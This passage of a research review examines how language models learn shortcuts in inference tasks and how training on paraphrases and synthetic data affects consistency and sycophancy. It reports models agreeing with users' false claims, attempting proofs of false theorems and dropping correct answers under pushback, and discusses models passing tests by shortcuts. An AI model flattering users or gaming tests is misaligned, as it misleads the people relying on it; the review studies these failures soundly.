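| Length | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change | Unchanged |
| Numbers | Quantities to compare or add up | Closed with 100 examples | Fell substantially |
| Misleading sentence | A distracting sentence added to the passage | About 60% closed with 400 examples | Fell by about 7% |

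The result for numbers is suspicious because a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules are enough to label more than 80% of that test correctly. For example, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled "neutral". In reading comprehension, the distracting sentence always came last, so a model could learn to ignore the end of the passage.

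The word-overlap and negation results, which count as successes under this method, have a similar weakness. Every example in a set ends with the same phrase, so a model can pass by learning to ignore that phrase. The model might still treat "not" as a sign of contradiction everywhere else. In a related experiment on inference from tables, *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) used 100 to 300 altered examples for training. Accuracy rose on altered test items but fell on the original tests.

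### Changing one property at a time

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) pointed out that inoculation cannot show whether a model has learned a kind of inference or only the dataset that represents it. To separate the two, they made the training and test examples differ in one chosen respect. They built templates from 58 MNLI premises and paid workers to fill the slots, which gave hundreds of sentences per template.

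Half of the work was about verbs such as "lend" and "bake", which allow both "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". "Some allies have promised to lend Italy land" implies that they have promised to lend land to Italy, but not that they have promised to lend Italy. The other half was about numbers. For example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years lasted more than 2, did not last less than 5, and may or may not have lasted 8.

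BERT trained only on MNLI labelled 51% of the verb items and 40% of the number items correctly. Rozen and colleagues then trained it on a broad mixture of these examples and tested it on templates it had not seen. With 4,000 verb examples, its accuracy on contradictions rose from almost 0% to 90%. The number items needed at least 10,000 examples, and accuracy on MNLI fell by up to 6.5%. By the logic of inoculation, BERT was able to learn both kinds of inference and had lacked only the training data.

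The controlled tests gave a more mixed answer.

- *New verbs.* When the test used the same sentence frames with different verbs, accuracy was about the same as with familiar verbs.
- *More complex sentences.* For the verb items, models trained on short, simple sentences did worse on long ones than models trained on long ones. Training on long sentences worked well for both. For the number items, complexity made a difference of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples.
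- *New numbers.* A model trained on numbers from 30 to 49 scored below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples, and had stopped improving. Numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 gave much the same result as those from 200 to 299.

The numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, so each pair would appear about 50 times in 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues think the model mostly memorised the pairs and which number in each was larger. The broad mixture had hidden this because its training and test numbers came from the same range.

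### New words, new constructions and new shortcuts

In these experiments BERT dealt best with new words. It handled HANS's vocabulary after training on swapped MNLI sentences, and it handled new verbs in familiar frames. Pretraining probably explains this, since BERT had already met those nouns and verbs in many similar positions. It failed on new numbers, and it seems to have had no comparable knowledge of which of two numbers is larger.

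In both McCoy and colleagues' experiment and Min and colleagues', the trained models did well on new constructions with phrases attached to nouns or relative clauses, but failed on passives. Results on the subsequence and constituent items show that counterexamples to one shortcut helped little with the others, even though a person who understood why the swapped sentences were wrong would have no trouble with the rest.

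A developer who trains a model on a template and tests it with new claims in the same template is therefore testing the kind of transfer that was easiest for BERT. The model that corrects the mathematics teacher about 17 times 6 might also correct her about new historical facts in the same frame, but still agree with her when the sentence is longer or the claim is inside another clause. In arithmetic, new numbers alone might make it fail.

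### When the truth of the conclusion is the shortcut

BERT relied too little on what sentences mean, whereas large language models may use facts about the world where the task doesn't call for them. "George Bush is a politician from Texas" is true, but it does not follow from "George Bush resided in Texas". A model that accepts the inference because the conclusion is true has judged truth correctly but given the wrong answer. The target feature in this task is whether the conclusion follows, so its truth is only a cue.

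McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured this bias in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They first asked each model whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the hypothesis rarely followed (they checked by hand and found that it still did in 9.6% of cases). The models wrongly accepted the inference about twice as often when they had judged the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so the bias was already present after pretraining. Instructions to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

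A second test replaced the people, places and things in each pair with others of the same type. India's exports of rice might become Helsinki's exports of apples. The logic stays the same, but the new statement probably never appeared in the model's training data. GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of the valid inferences in their original form, 66.5% with obscure names and 55.3% with well-known ones. Models seemed to reason less well about an unfamiliar statement when the names in it were more common in their training data.

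McKenna and colleagues also compared items where going by the conclusion's truth alone gives the right label with items where it gives the wrong one. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5. The drop varied between datasets, and on an older one PaLM fell only from 87.1 to 83.4.

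*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) works around the bias by having a model rewrite the premise as several statements it classifies as true, then combining its answers to the resulting questions. Another approach is to train on counterexamples, which here are valid inferences with false conclusions.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, generated counterexample data automatically. They extracted rules such as "was assassinated in" implies "died in" from news articles, then filled the slots with random names of the right type. One resulting pair has the premise "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and the conclusion "Steve Jobs died in London". They made 5,500 valid pairs this way and 5,500 invalid ones by replacing the verb phrase. The conclusions in both groups are mostly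 false, so knowing whether a conclusion is true barely helps a model predict whether the pair is valid.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models on the 11,000 pairs. They defined the bias as

P(accepts the inference | model believes the conclusion) − P(accepts the inference | it does not),

which should be zero, and measured it on pairs with random premises. The table gives this difference in percentage points. The other two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model separates valid from invalid inferences at different confidence thresholds. Higher is better.

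| Before → after training | Bias | Original test | Test with well-known names swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama 8B | 26.0 → 7.6 | 69.3 → 71.5 | 61.0 → 68.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 → 6.0 | 66.9 → 73.7 | 59.1 → 71.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.0 → 13.0 | 69.8 → 72.8 | 60.0 → 72.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.2 → 8.3 | 77.4 → 77.5 | 69.6 → 76.7 |

Before training, replacing the names lowered every model's score by about 8 points or more, but after training the drop was less than 3 points. Giving the models worked examples and asking them to reason step by step also reduced the bias, but much less than training did, and it lowered their scores on the tests with new names.

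These tests resemble the training data in some ways. Both contain random names, and the researchers replaced verb phrases to make both the invalid training pairs and the random-premise test. But the bias also fell on the unaltered test, from 21.3 to 6.1 for Llama 3 8B. Scores rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points on everyday sentences from SNLI with some of the nouns replaced. Cheng and colleagues also examined how the prompt's wording affected the results, and concluded that the models had learned about inference and not just memorised the prompts.

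In a follow-up, *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found that the same data had strengthened another cue, the relative frequency of the verbs. They counted how common the verbs in each pair are in ordinary text. In the valid training pairs, the verb in the conclusion was on average almost six times as common as the verb in the premise. In the invalid pairs, it was less than a third as common. A model could therefore label many pairs correctly by accepting any inference from a rarer verb to a more common one. The researchers split the original test by whether this rule gives the right answer and used the same kind of score as before.

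| Before → after training | Frequency gives the right answer | Frequency gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama 8B | 73.5 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 → 83.6 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 → 85.3 | 70.6 → 69.7 |

Frequency is a partly relevant cue, because general verbs tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often implies a general one. For example, whoever whispers to someone also talks to them. The models may therefore have learned something about generality, which is part of the right rule. But a model that had learned the whole rule should also have improved in the second column, where the changes ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.6. In the first column, the three smaller models gained between 7 and 18 points. The counterexamples made the models depend much less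 on whether a conclusion was true, but most of the improvement on the original test came from pairs where the more common verb predicted the answer.

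## Training on paraphrases and testing on unseen wordings

BERT performed better on new words in a familiar sentence frame than on a new frame. To address this, researchers can word each question in many ways and train the model to give the same answer every time. They can also test the model on rewordings held out of training. Researchers use similar methods to reduce sycophancy and to check reward models and probes. For example, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that near-perfect probes performed close to chance on reworded questions.

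### Measuring answers across rewordings

Suppose a developer takes four claims, including the mathematics teacher's, and words each in eight ways. The model says whether each claim is true, which gives 32 verdicts. Four measures are in common use:

- *Mean accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- *All-right accuracy* is the consistency score from contrast sets, applied to rewordings: a claim counts only if every verdict on it is right.
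- *Any-right accuracy* is the share of claims that the model judges correctly in at least one wording.
- *Agreement* is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of one claim get the same verdict.

If n_c of the V wordings get the verdict c, the agreement for that claim is

Σ n_c (n_c − 1) / [V (V − 1)], summed over the verdicts c.

With six verdicts of "false" and two of "true", this is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (8 × 7), or 57%. The table compares four possible models.

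| Right verdicts on each claim, out of 8 | Mean accuracy (%) | All right (%) | Any right (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 75 | 0 | 100 | 57 |
| 8, 8, 8, 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 37.5 | 0 | 100 | 46 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Mean accuracy doesn't distinguish the top two models, and agreement doesn't distinguish a model that is always wrong from one that is always right. All-right accuracy also depends on the number of wordings. A model with a 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, would score 59% with five wordings and 43% with eight, so these scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of wordings.

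### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Shaib and colleagues gave each kind of fact its own grammatical pattern in training, then tested the OLMo-2 models in five conditions. For facts about countries, the model reads a name such as "Catalonia" followed by a sentence frame and has to supply "Spain".

- *Exact* is the training frame: "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".
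- *Synonym* keeps the pattern and roughly the meaning: "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to".
- *Antonym* keeps the pattern but uses opposites: "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with".
- *Disfluent* fills the pattern with random words: "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under".
- *Paraphrase* keeps the meaning but changes the pattern, with an opening such as "One would be correct to state that".

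The table gives the share of correct completions, first with frames from the fact's own subject area and then with frames from another area.

| Correct (%), own area → another area | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonym | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonym | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Disfluent | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
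| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

Within a subject area, the smallest model lost 40 points when the sentence was a paraphrase, while the largest lost only 10. Larger models did not have the same advantage on frames from another area. The low scores on disfluent text show that the grammatical pattern alone was not enough to produce the answer.

Two details of the design weaken the result. The researchers wrote frames that mention only some connection between two things, to avoid giving away the subject area, so a frame's meaning doesn't determine which connection the model should complete. Given the country frame and "United Kingdom", one model answered "England" instead of the expected "London", which is hardly an error. The two reversals in the antonym frame quoted above also cancel out, since lacking detachment from something means being attached to it.

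Shaib and colleagues' evidence from models they had not trained is even weaker. They counted a frame as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly in it, then tested synonyms of the familiar and unfamiliar frames. On a task about the mood of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% on the familiar frames and 36% on the others. The same gap would appear if some frames were harder than others. The researchers call their GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether the model trained on these frames.

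### Steady averages and changing answers

There is better evidence that wording affects ordinary models. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded near-copies and any that failed two automatic checks of meaning. They also switched off random sampling, so a changed answer had to come from the changed wording.

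Rewording the questions usually changed mean accuracy by less than 5 points. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wording of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 37.4% on average across wordings. But its result varied with the wording on 30% of the questions. Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and by majority vote across wordings. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

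Some of these changes are to or from declining to answer, which the researchers counted as a separate result on factual questions. Qwen3 0.6B answered none of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, but its majority result differed from its original one on 9% of them. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable, though neither group was fully stable.

Larger changes in wording can lower scores more. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models averaged 61.5% on original questions, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that referred to things indirectly. GPT-4o's score did not drop on the indirect versions, while Qwen3-235B's fell by 14.6 points. Some failure rates hardly depend on wording. On 50 samples from *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories, GPT-5.2 failed the sycophancy test 52%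 of the time both before and after rewording.

### Training on five or ten formats

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models to give the same answer across different wordings, without giving them the right answers. They put each item, such as a premise and a hypothesis, into 4 to 15 *formats*, which are templates from the public collection PromptSource. If more than half of the formats led to the same answer, the training made that answer more probable in every format. Where the model's answer was uncertain or differed from the majority, the training also moved its probabilities towards the average of the formats that most clearly favoured the majority answer. They did not train on items without a majority answer.

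The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 11 datasets and tested it on new items in the same formats. On average, agreement rose by 11.6 points and F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 8.9. The standard deviation of F1 across formats fell by 3.3. Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results. An earlier method, which pulls all formats towards their plain average, barely changed agreement and raised F1 by only 1.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from following the majority, which helps only where the majority is usually right.

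| Qwen2.5-3B, before → after | F1 | Standard deviation across formats | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, completing a passage | 35.4 → 70.3 | 2.2 → 2.1 | 50.9 → 77.0 |
| ANLI R1, language inference | 39.2 → 58.4 | 14.0 → 2.6 | 52.3 → 78.9 |
| CB, language inference | 31.7 → 31.8 | 19.5 → 19.2 | 46.7 → 50.3 |
| WSC, what a pronoun refers to | 42.4 → 41.7 | 11.8 → 12.1 | 74.3 → 75.2 |
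| WiC, whether a word keeps its meaning | 11.5 → 10.0 | 17.5 → 16.7 | 85.0 → 87.0 |

Hejabi and colleagues tested on unseen formats using the three parts of ANLI, with 15 formats each, and RTE, another inference dataset, with 10. They trained on the first five formats, and for ANLI also on the first ten, and always tested on the last five. F1 and agreement on the unseen formats generally rose, and the variation between formats shrank. Going from five training formats to ten brought further gains on the first two parts of ANLI, but performance dipped slightly on the third, ANLI R3. Performance on R3 improved again with 15 formats, but by then the training data included the test formats.

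These unseen formats are fairly similar to the training ones. They come from the same collection, and a format changes the instruction and the names of the answer options but leaves the premise and hypothesis as they were. For the mathematics teacher, this would mean replacing "Do you agree?" with "Is this true?" and leaving her claim unchanged. Hejabi and colleagues did not test spelling mistakes, heavy formatting noise or rewordings in other languages.

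They did test a larger change by training on one dataset and testing on the other ten. F1 rose in 74 of 80 such pairs, and agreement rose in 64. Training on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, raised F1 on the other datasets by 11.8 points on average. COPA provided only 300 training items, which can't have taught the model much about language inference or pronouns. More likely, the model got better at answering multiple-choice prompts in general. That improvement is broader than learning a few templates, but it isn't evidence that the model judges content better.

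Two other studies suggest that narrow training can carry over to new wordings. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a model learned invented words for properties such as brevity or flattery. After training on a single template, it could combine or negate these words quite well, and more templates improved this. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), models learned to draw samples from a stated probability distribution. All 12 models did better on their worst wording after fine-tuning than on their best wording before it. The wording changes were mild, such as adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather or giving the same parameters in a data format, and the smallest models still had trouble with the data format.

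### Training on generated paraphrases

Unlike a change of format, a paraphrase changes the wording of the question itself. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write difficult paraphrases of factual questions. A paraphrase received no reward if another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that its meaning had changed. It received more reward for differing from other paraphrases of the same question, and in the final stage it also had to make a small model answer wrongly.

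The resulting paraphrases also caused errors in much larger models. When GPT-5 had answered a question from the SimpleQuestions dataset correctly, a single paraphrase led it to a wrong answer 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases did so 26% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40% and 87%.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrased SimpleQuestions items paired with the original correct answers. For each question, they tested the model on eight paraphrases from each of four generators, three of which had produced none of the training data. They also tested it on PopQA, a different set of factual questions.

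| Before → after training (%) | Mean accuracy | All right | Any right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, paraphrases by Hallucination-R1 | 21.2 → 26.4 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 |
| SimpleQuestions, by DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6 → 26.3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 |
| SimpleQuestions, by Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2 → 26.7 | 6.3 → 18.7 | 41.2 → 35.9 |
| SimpleQuestions, by Qwen3-8B | 24.5 → 27.4 | 10.8 → 19.1 | 40.8 → 35.9 |
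| PopQA, by Hallucination-R1 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 3.8 → 8.1 | 24.3 → 23.0 |
| PopQA, by DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 → 17.9 | 6.1 → 10.6 | 26.5 → 24.5 |
| PopQA, by Qwen2.5-32B | 16.7 → 18.1 | 7.9 → 11.1 | 26.2 → 24.1 |
| PopQA, by Qwen3-8B | 17.1 → 18.7 | 9.2 → 12.9 | 24.5 → 23.0 |

All-right accuracy rose most, mean accuracy rose modestly, and any-right accuracy fell in every row. With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, the share of questions that the model got right in some wordings and wrong in others fell from 36% to 18%. About two thirds of that drop was matched by a net rise in questions it got right in every wording, and one third by a net rise in questions it got wrong in every wording. Some of the correct answers it lost may have been lucky guesses, since eight wordings give a model eight chances to guess right.

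Yu and colleagues did not include a control model fine-tuned on the same questions in their original wording, so it is hard to say how much the paraphrases contributed. Training on the original wording might also have raised mean accuracy and made answers more uniform, for instance by teaching the model what sort of answers SimpleQuestions uses.

### Whether one model's paraphrases share a style

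Language models paraphrase in characteristic ways. On a diversity scale from 0 to 1, Yu and colleagues scored their own generator's paraphrases at 0.93, DeepSeek-V3's at 0.88 and Qwen3-8B's at 0.48. Qwen3-8B's scored lowest because they tended to stay close to the original. A model trained on one generator's output could learn to recognise that generator's phrasing, just as BERT could often recognise crowdworkers' edits.

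Qwen3-8B did not gain most on paraphrases from the generator that wrote its training data. Its all-right accuracy on SimpleQuestions rose by 10.9 points on those paraphrases and by 12.6, 12.4 and 8.3 points on the other three generators' paraphrases. This is good evidence that the model did not mainly learn a style peculiar to one generator, but it does not rule out a style common to all four. Yu and colleagues gave every generator the same instruction, which suggested passive voice, double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Three of the four generators also come from the Qwen family or started from one of its models.

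Other researchers have guarded against this problem or checked for it. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, always took the paraphraser from a different model family than the model being tested, and still found accuracy drops of 6 to 10 points. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) ran tests with Claude's paraphrases, repeated them with paraphrases by Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5, and found the same pattern of results. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that the choice of paraphraser made little difference to its fine-tuning method. In all of these checks, though, the paraphraser is a language model instructed to reword something, and people write differently when they type questions in a hurry or mention a false claim halfway through an email.

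The two main training studies therefore leave different gaps. Hejabi and colleagues avoid machine-written paraphrases but never reword the item itself, while Yu and colleagues reword the question but test only on machine-written versions. Testing on questions that people phrased in their own way would help close both gaps.

### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Training for consistency can lower accuracy even when the test wordings are truly new. In the example with eight wordings, a model that judges only three wordings of each claim correctly has the wrong majority verdict on every claim. If it always gave its majority verdict, agreement would rise from 46% to 100% and mean accuracy would fall from 37.5% to zero. Hejabi and colleagues saw a mild form of this on WiC, where agreement rose and F1 fell in both models they trained.

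A model can answer consistently across paraphrases without being accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on five paraphrases of every question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent, with a correlation of −0.51. Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%. This would happen if each always chose the same option number, which would make it perfectly consistent regardless of the question.

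Training on correct answers reduces the risk but does not remove it. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to restate each question, paraphrase it, and check that they would choose the same option for both versions. The same two language models wrote the paraphrases for training and for testing. On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. On mathematics, consistency and accuracy moved in opposite directions for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama's answers became more consistent, with the average spread in its accuracy across versions of a question falling from 0.26 to 0.20, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 40.5%, but its answers became slightly less consistent.

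## Training models to ignore a mistaken user

Paraphrase training teaches a model to ignore how someone words a question. To reduce sycophancy in a similar way, a developer can keep a claim fixed, vary the user's opinion of it, and train the model to give the same verdict each time. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this with Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. Later studies still use their experiment as a baseline.

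### False sums and survey questions

One of their tests used survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, which have no agreed answer. Each prompt included a short biography that revealed the user's view, and the researchers counted how often the model chose the same view. The other test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. To make the errors obvious, the researchers multiplied each correct total by a random factor of at least 100,000. Every model except the smallest rejected nearly all of these sums when the prompt gave no user opinion, but all the models tended to accept a sum when the prompt described the user as a professor of mathematics who agreed with it.

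The training data contained no arithmetic and no questions of opinion. The researchers built it in five steps.

1. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets, for tasks such as judging the tone of film reviews, language inference and spotting duplicate questions.
2. They turned each example into a true or a false claim. A true claim might be that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, and the false version that it is not positive sentiment.
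3. They added a user who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random, so the opinion carried no information about the truth.
4. They put everything into one template. The user gives a name, an age, a post at a leading university and a PhD in linguistics, states an opinion of the claim, and asks whether the model agrees with it.
5. They took 100,000 of these prompts, removed the opinions, and asked each model about the bare claims. They then dropped every prompt whose claim that model had misjudged.

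They fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on a mix of five parts this data to one part ordinary instruction data. The fine-tuning took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

After the training, the models repeated the user's view on the survey questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. When the questions came without biographies, training did not significantly change the models' answers, so it had affected how they responded to the user and not their answers about the topics themselves. The three larger models rejected nearly all the false sums, whether or not the professor endorsed them, but the smallest model accepted all of them. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than 2%.

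### Why the model has to know the answer

The filter in the last step matters because a model can learn that the user's opinion is irrelevant only from claims whose truth it already knows. If the model can't tell whether the claims are true, the right answer agrees with the user half the time, for no reason that the model can detect. Wei and colleagues argue that the model may then learn to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. If the model does know which claims are true, the right answer matches the truth every time and the user's opinion only half the time.

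The 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the false sums without the filter and was almost always right with it. The smallest model did badly either way. Wei and colleagues suggest that this model had judged many training claims correctly only by luck, so the filter couldn't pick out the claims the model could reliably judge.

The wording of the false claims offers another possible explanation. In the researchers' data, every true claim says that a text *is* its label and every false claim says that it *is not*. A model could therefore answer the training prompts correctly by agreeing with "is" and disagreeing with "is not", without judging the text. (Seven of the datasets have labels that themselves begin with "Not", which makes the cue slightly harder to use.) None of the false sums contains "not", so a model with this rule would accept them all, as the smallest model did. The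 larger models rejected the sums, so they can't have relied on this rule alone. A developer could separate the two explanations by making some claims false without using "not", for example by calling an enthusiastic review negative.

Filtering out claims the model can't judge may also keep it from learning to rely on the phrase "is not". In prompts with such claims, that phrase may be the only part that predicts the right answer, so training on them would reward the model for using it.

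### What the tests could not rule out

The improvement on arithmetic is good evidence that the larger models learned more than the topics in their training data, but weaker evidence that they learned to judge claims regardless of wording. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the largest gains came on the false sums and the survey questions about language research, the two tests that most resemble the training template. Gains were smaller on philosophy and politics, where the prompts resemble it less. All the tests used the same basic prompt format, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the results would hold in others.

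They also did not test true sums. In preliminary trials, the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognise a correct sum even without a user's opinion. It is harder to confirm that 49 + 48 is 97 than to see that it isn't 2 million. With only false sums, a model that rejects every sum would score 100%, and so would one that contradicts every user, as in the earlier comparison of four rules. The survey results make it unlikely that the models had begun contradicting users everywhere, since that would have reduced agreement by much more than 10%, but they don't rule out a narrower habit of rejecting any sum.

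Training for more than about 1,000 steps did not help. On the false sums, performance changed most in the first 500 steps and then stayed about the same. On the survey questions, sycophancy fell for about 1,000 steps and then slowly rose again. Wei and colleagues suggest that the data is simple and the models learn it quickly. The later rise would also be consistent with a model fitting one template more and more closely, but the researchers did not test this.

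The amount of new data also affected results on the two tests differently. When the new prompts made up only 16% of the training mix, the larger models already did much better on the false sums. On the survey questions, sycophancy kept falling as the share rose, and some of the largest drops came above 66%. A model's success on one test was therefore a poor guide to how much training it needed for the other.

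### Later tests of the same method

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* replaced the single template with more varied opinions. In it, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions on subjects such as science, health and world capitals, each with a user's statement. One statement, "I live in Yangon and Yangon is the capital", comes before a question about whether Naypyidaw is the capital of Myanmar. As a baseline for their own method, they trained SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to answer 800 of the questions correctly, both with and without the statement.

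After training, the share of answers to 100 new questions that changed when the user's statement was present fell from 24% to 1%. The improvement also held under a system prompt that the model had not trained on, which asked it to answer the question and predict how many people would answer "true". Under that prompt, 2% of answers changed.

Another method in the comparison, *pinpoint tuning*, did much worse when the prompt changed. It adjusts only the parts of the network that contribute most to sycophancy, here 32 attention heads. Under the training prompt, it reduced changed answers to 3%. Under an unfamiliar prompt, 19% of answers changed, and accuracy fell by 12 points when the user's statement was included and by 15 points when it wasn't. Testing with only the training prompt would have missed the difference between the two methods, because their results there were nearly equal.

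The baseline's result is strong, but it covers one small model, one training run and questions from a single collection. In the examples Mytsyk and colleagues publish, the user is always mistaken. If the same is true of the rest of the collection, a model could pass by judging the question when the user makes no statement and contradicting the user when they make one.

Their own method trains without correct answers. It rewards an answer that appears more often among the model's sampled responses than those responses predicted. This reduced the share of answers that changed from 23% to 4% on SmolLM3, but made no statistically significant difference on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. They tested the baseline only on SmolLM3, so its results might not carry over to other models either.

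In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) did test across datasets. Their method, SMART, searches through many chains of reasoning for each prompt, then trains the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding a correct final answer and each step that makes the correct answer more certain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on agree-or-disagree prompts like those of Wei and colleagues, then tested it on SycophancyEval, a separate set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

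| Llama 2 on SycophancyEval | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No mistaken suggestion | 48.9 |
| Mistaken suggestion, no extra training | 6.8 |
| Mistaken suggestion, SMART trained on agree-or-disagree prompts | 24.5 |
| Mistaken suggestion, SMART trained on SycophancyEval | 48.4 |

Training on the other dataset produced just over two fifths of the gain from training on SycophancyEval itself. Most of that smaller gain came from the reasoning examples rather than the reinforcement learning, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same reasoning reached 23.9%. Beigi and colleagues give no cross-dataset score for fine-tuning on plain agree-or-disagree answers, the method closest to the original.

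They did test that simpler method on a different kind of pressure. After training the model on prompts that contain a user's mistake, they tested it on conversations in which it first answers correctly and the user then objects, "I don't think that is correct. Are you sure?" The trained model was right 8.2% of the time, no better than the untrained model's reported 12.4%. SMART reached 31.6% when trained on prompts containing a mistake and 51.6% when trained on conversations with an objection. A model can therefore learn to resist a wrong suggestion and still abandon a correct answer when the user questions it.

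### False theorems

In most of these tests, a model could find the answer fairly easily if it ignored the user. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) uses much harder problems. Its 501 problems come from 2025 mathematics competitions, and GPT-5-mini turned each into a false but plausible statement. For example, a request to prove that a polynomial has a nonreal root became a request to prove that it has none. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked every altered problem. A response counted as sycophantic if it offered a proof of the false statement without noticing the flaw. GPT-5 had the lowest sycophancy rate of the eleven models tested, at 28.5%.

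The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to try to reduce the rate. They collected about 15,000 other problems and altered half of them in the same way, without the expert check. From more than 30,000 of the model's own responses, they kept those that disproved an altered statement and recovered the original, or that attempted a valid problem. In the final mix, 90% of the training examples involved altered statements and 10% were valid problems.

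The sycophancy rate fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%. The starting figure has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so chance could explain much of the drop. The model's score on the original, valid problems rose from 33.6% to 37.9%, so the heavy emphasis on false statements did not make it reject everything.

The gain was probably so small because of the difficulty of the test problems. Among the proof problems, Qwen3-4B accepted 44% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 67% when it couldn't. This fits the reasoning behind the filter, since a model that can't tell whether a theorem is true has little basis for rejecting it. The researchers had similarly filtered the training examples, keeping only responses in which the model had caught the error, but the test contained many problems beyond its ability. Unfamiliar wording can't explain the small gain, because the training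 and test problems came from the same procedure.

But lack of ability explains only part of this. Instructing the same model to check each statement before trying to prove it reduced the rate to 43.7%. When the model also reviewed and revised its work repeatedly, with a warning about sycophancy, the rate fell to 32.1%. The model could therefore detect many false statements that it still tried to prove after fine-tuning.

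The mathematics teacher gives an opinion and asks for a verdict, whereas the user in a BrokenMath prompt asks for a proof and assumes the theorem is true. To object, the model has to question the task itself. Qwen3-4B mostly attempted whichever proof the user requested. When Petrov and colleagues asked it to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried 97.7% of the time.

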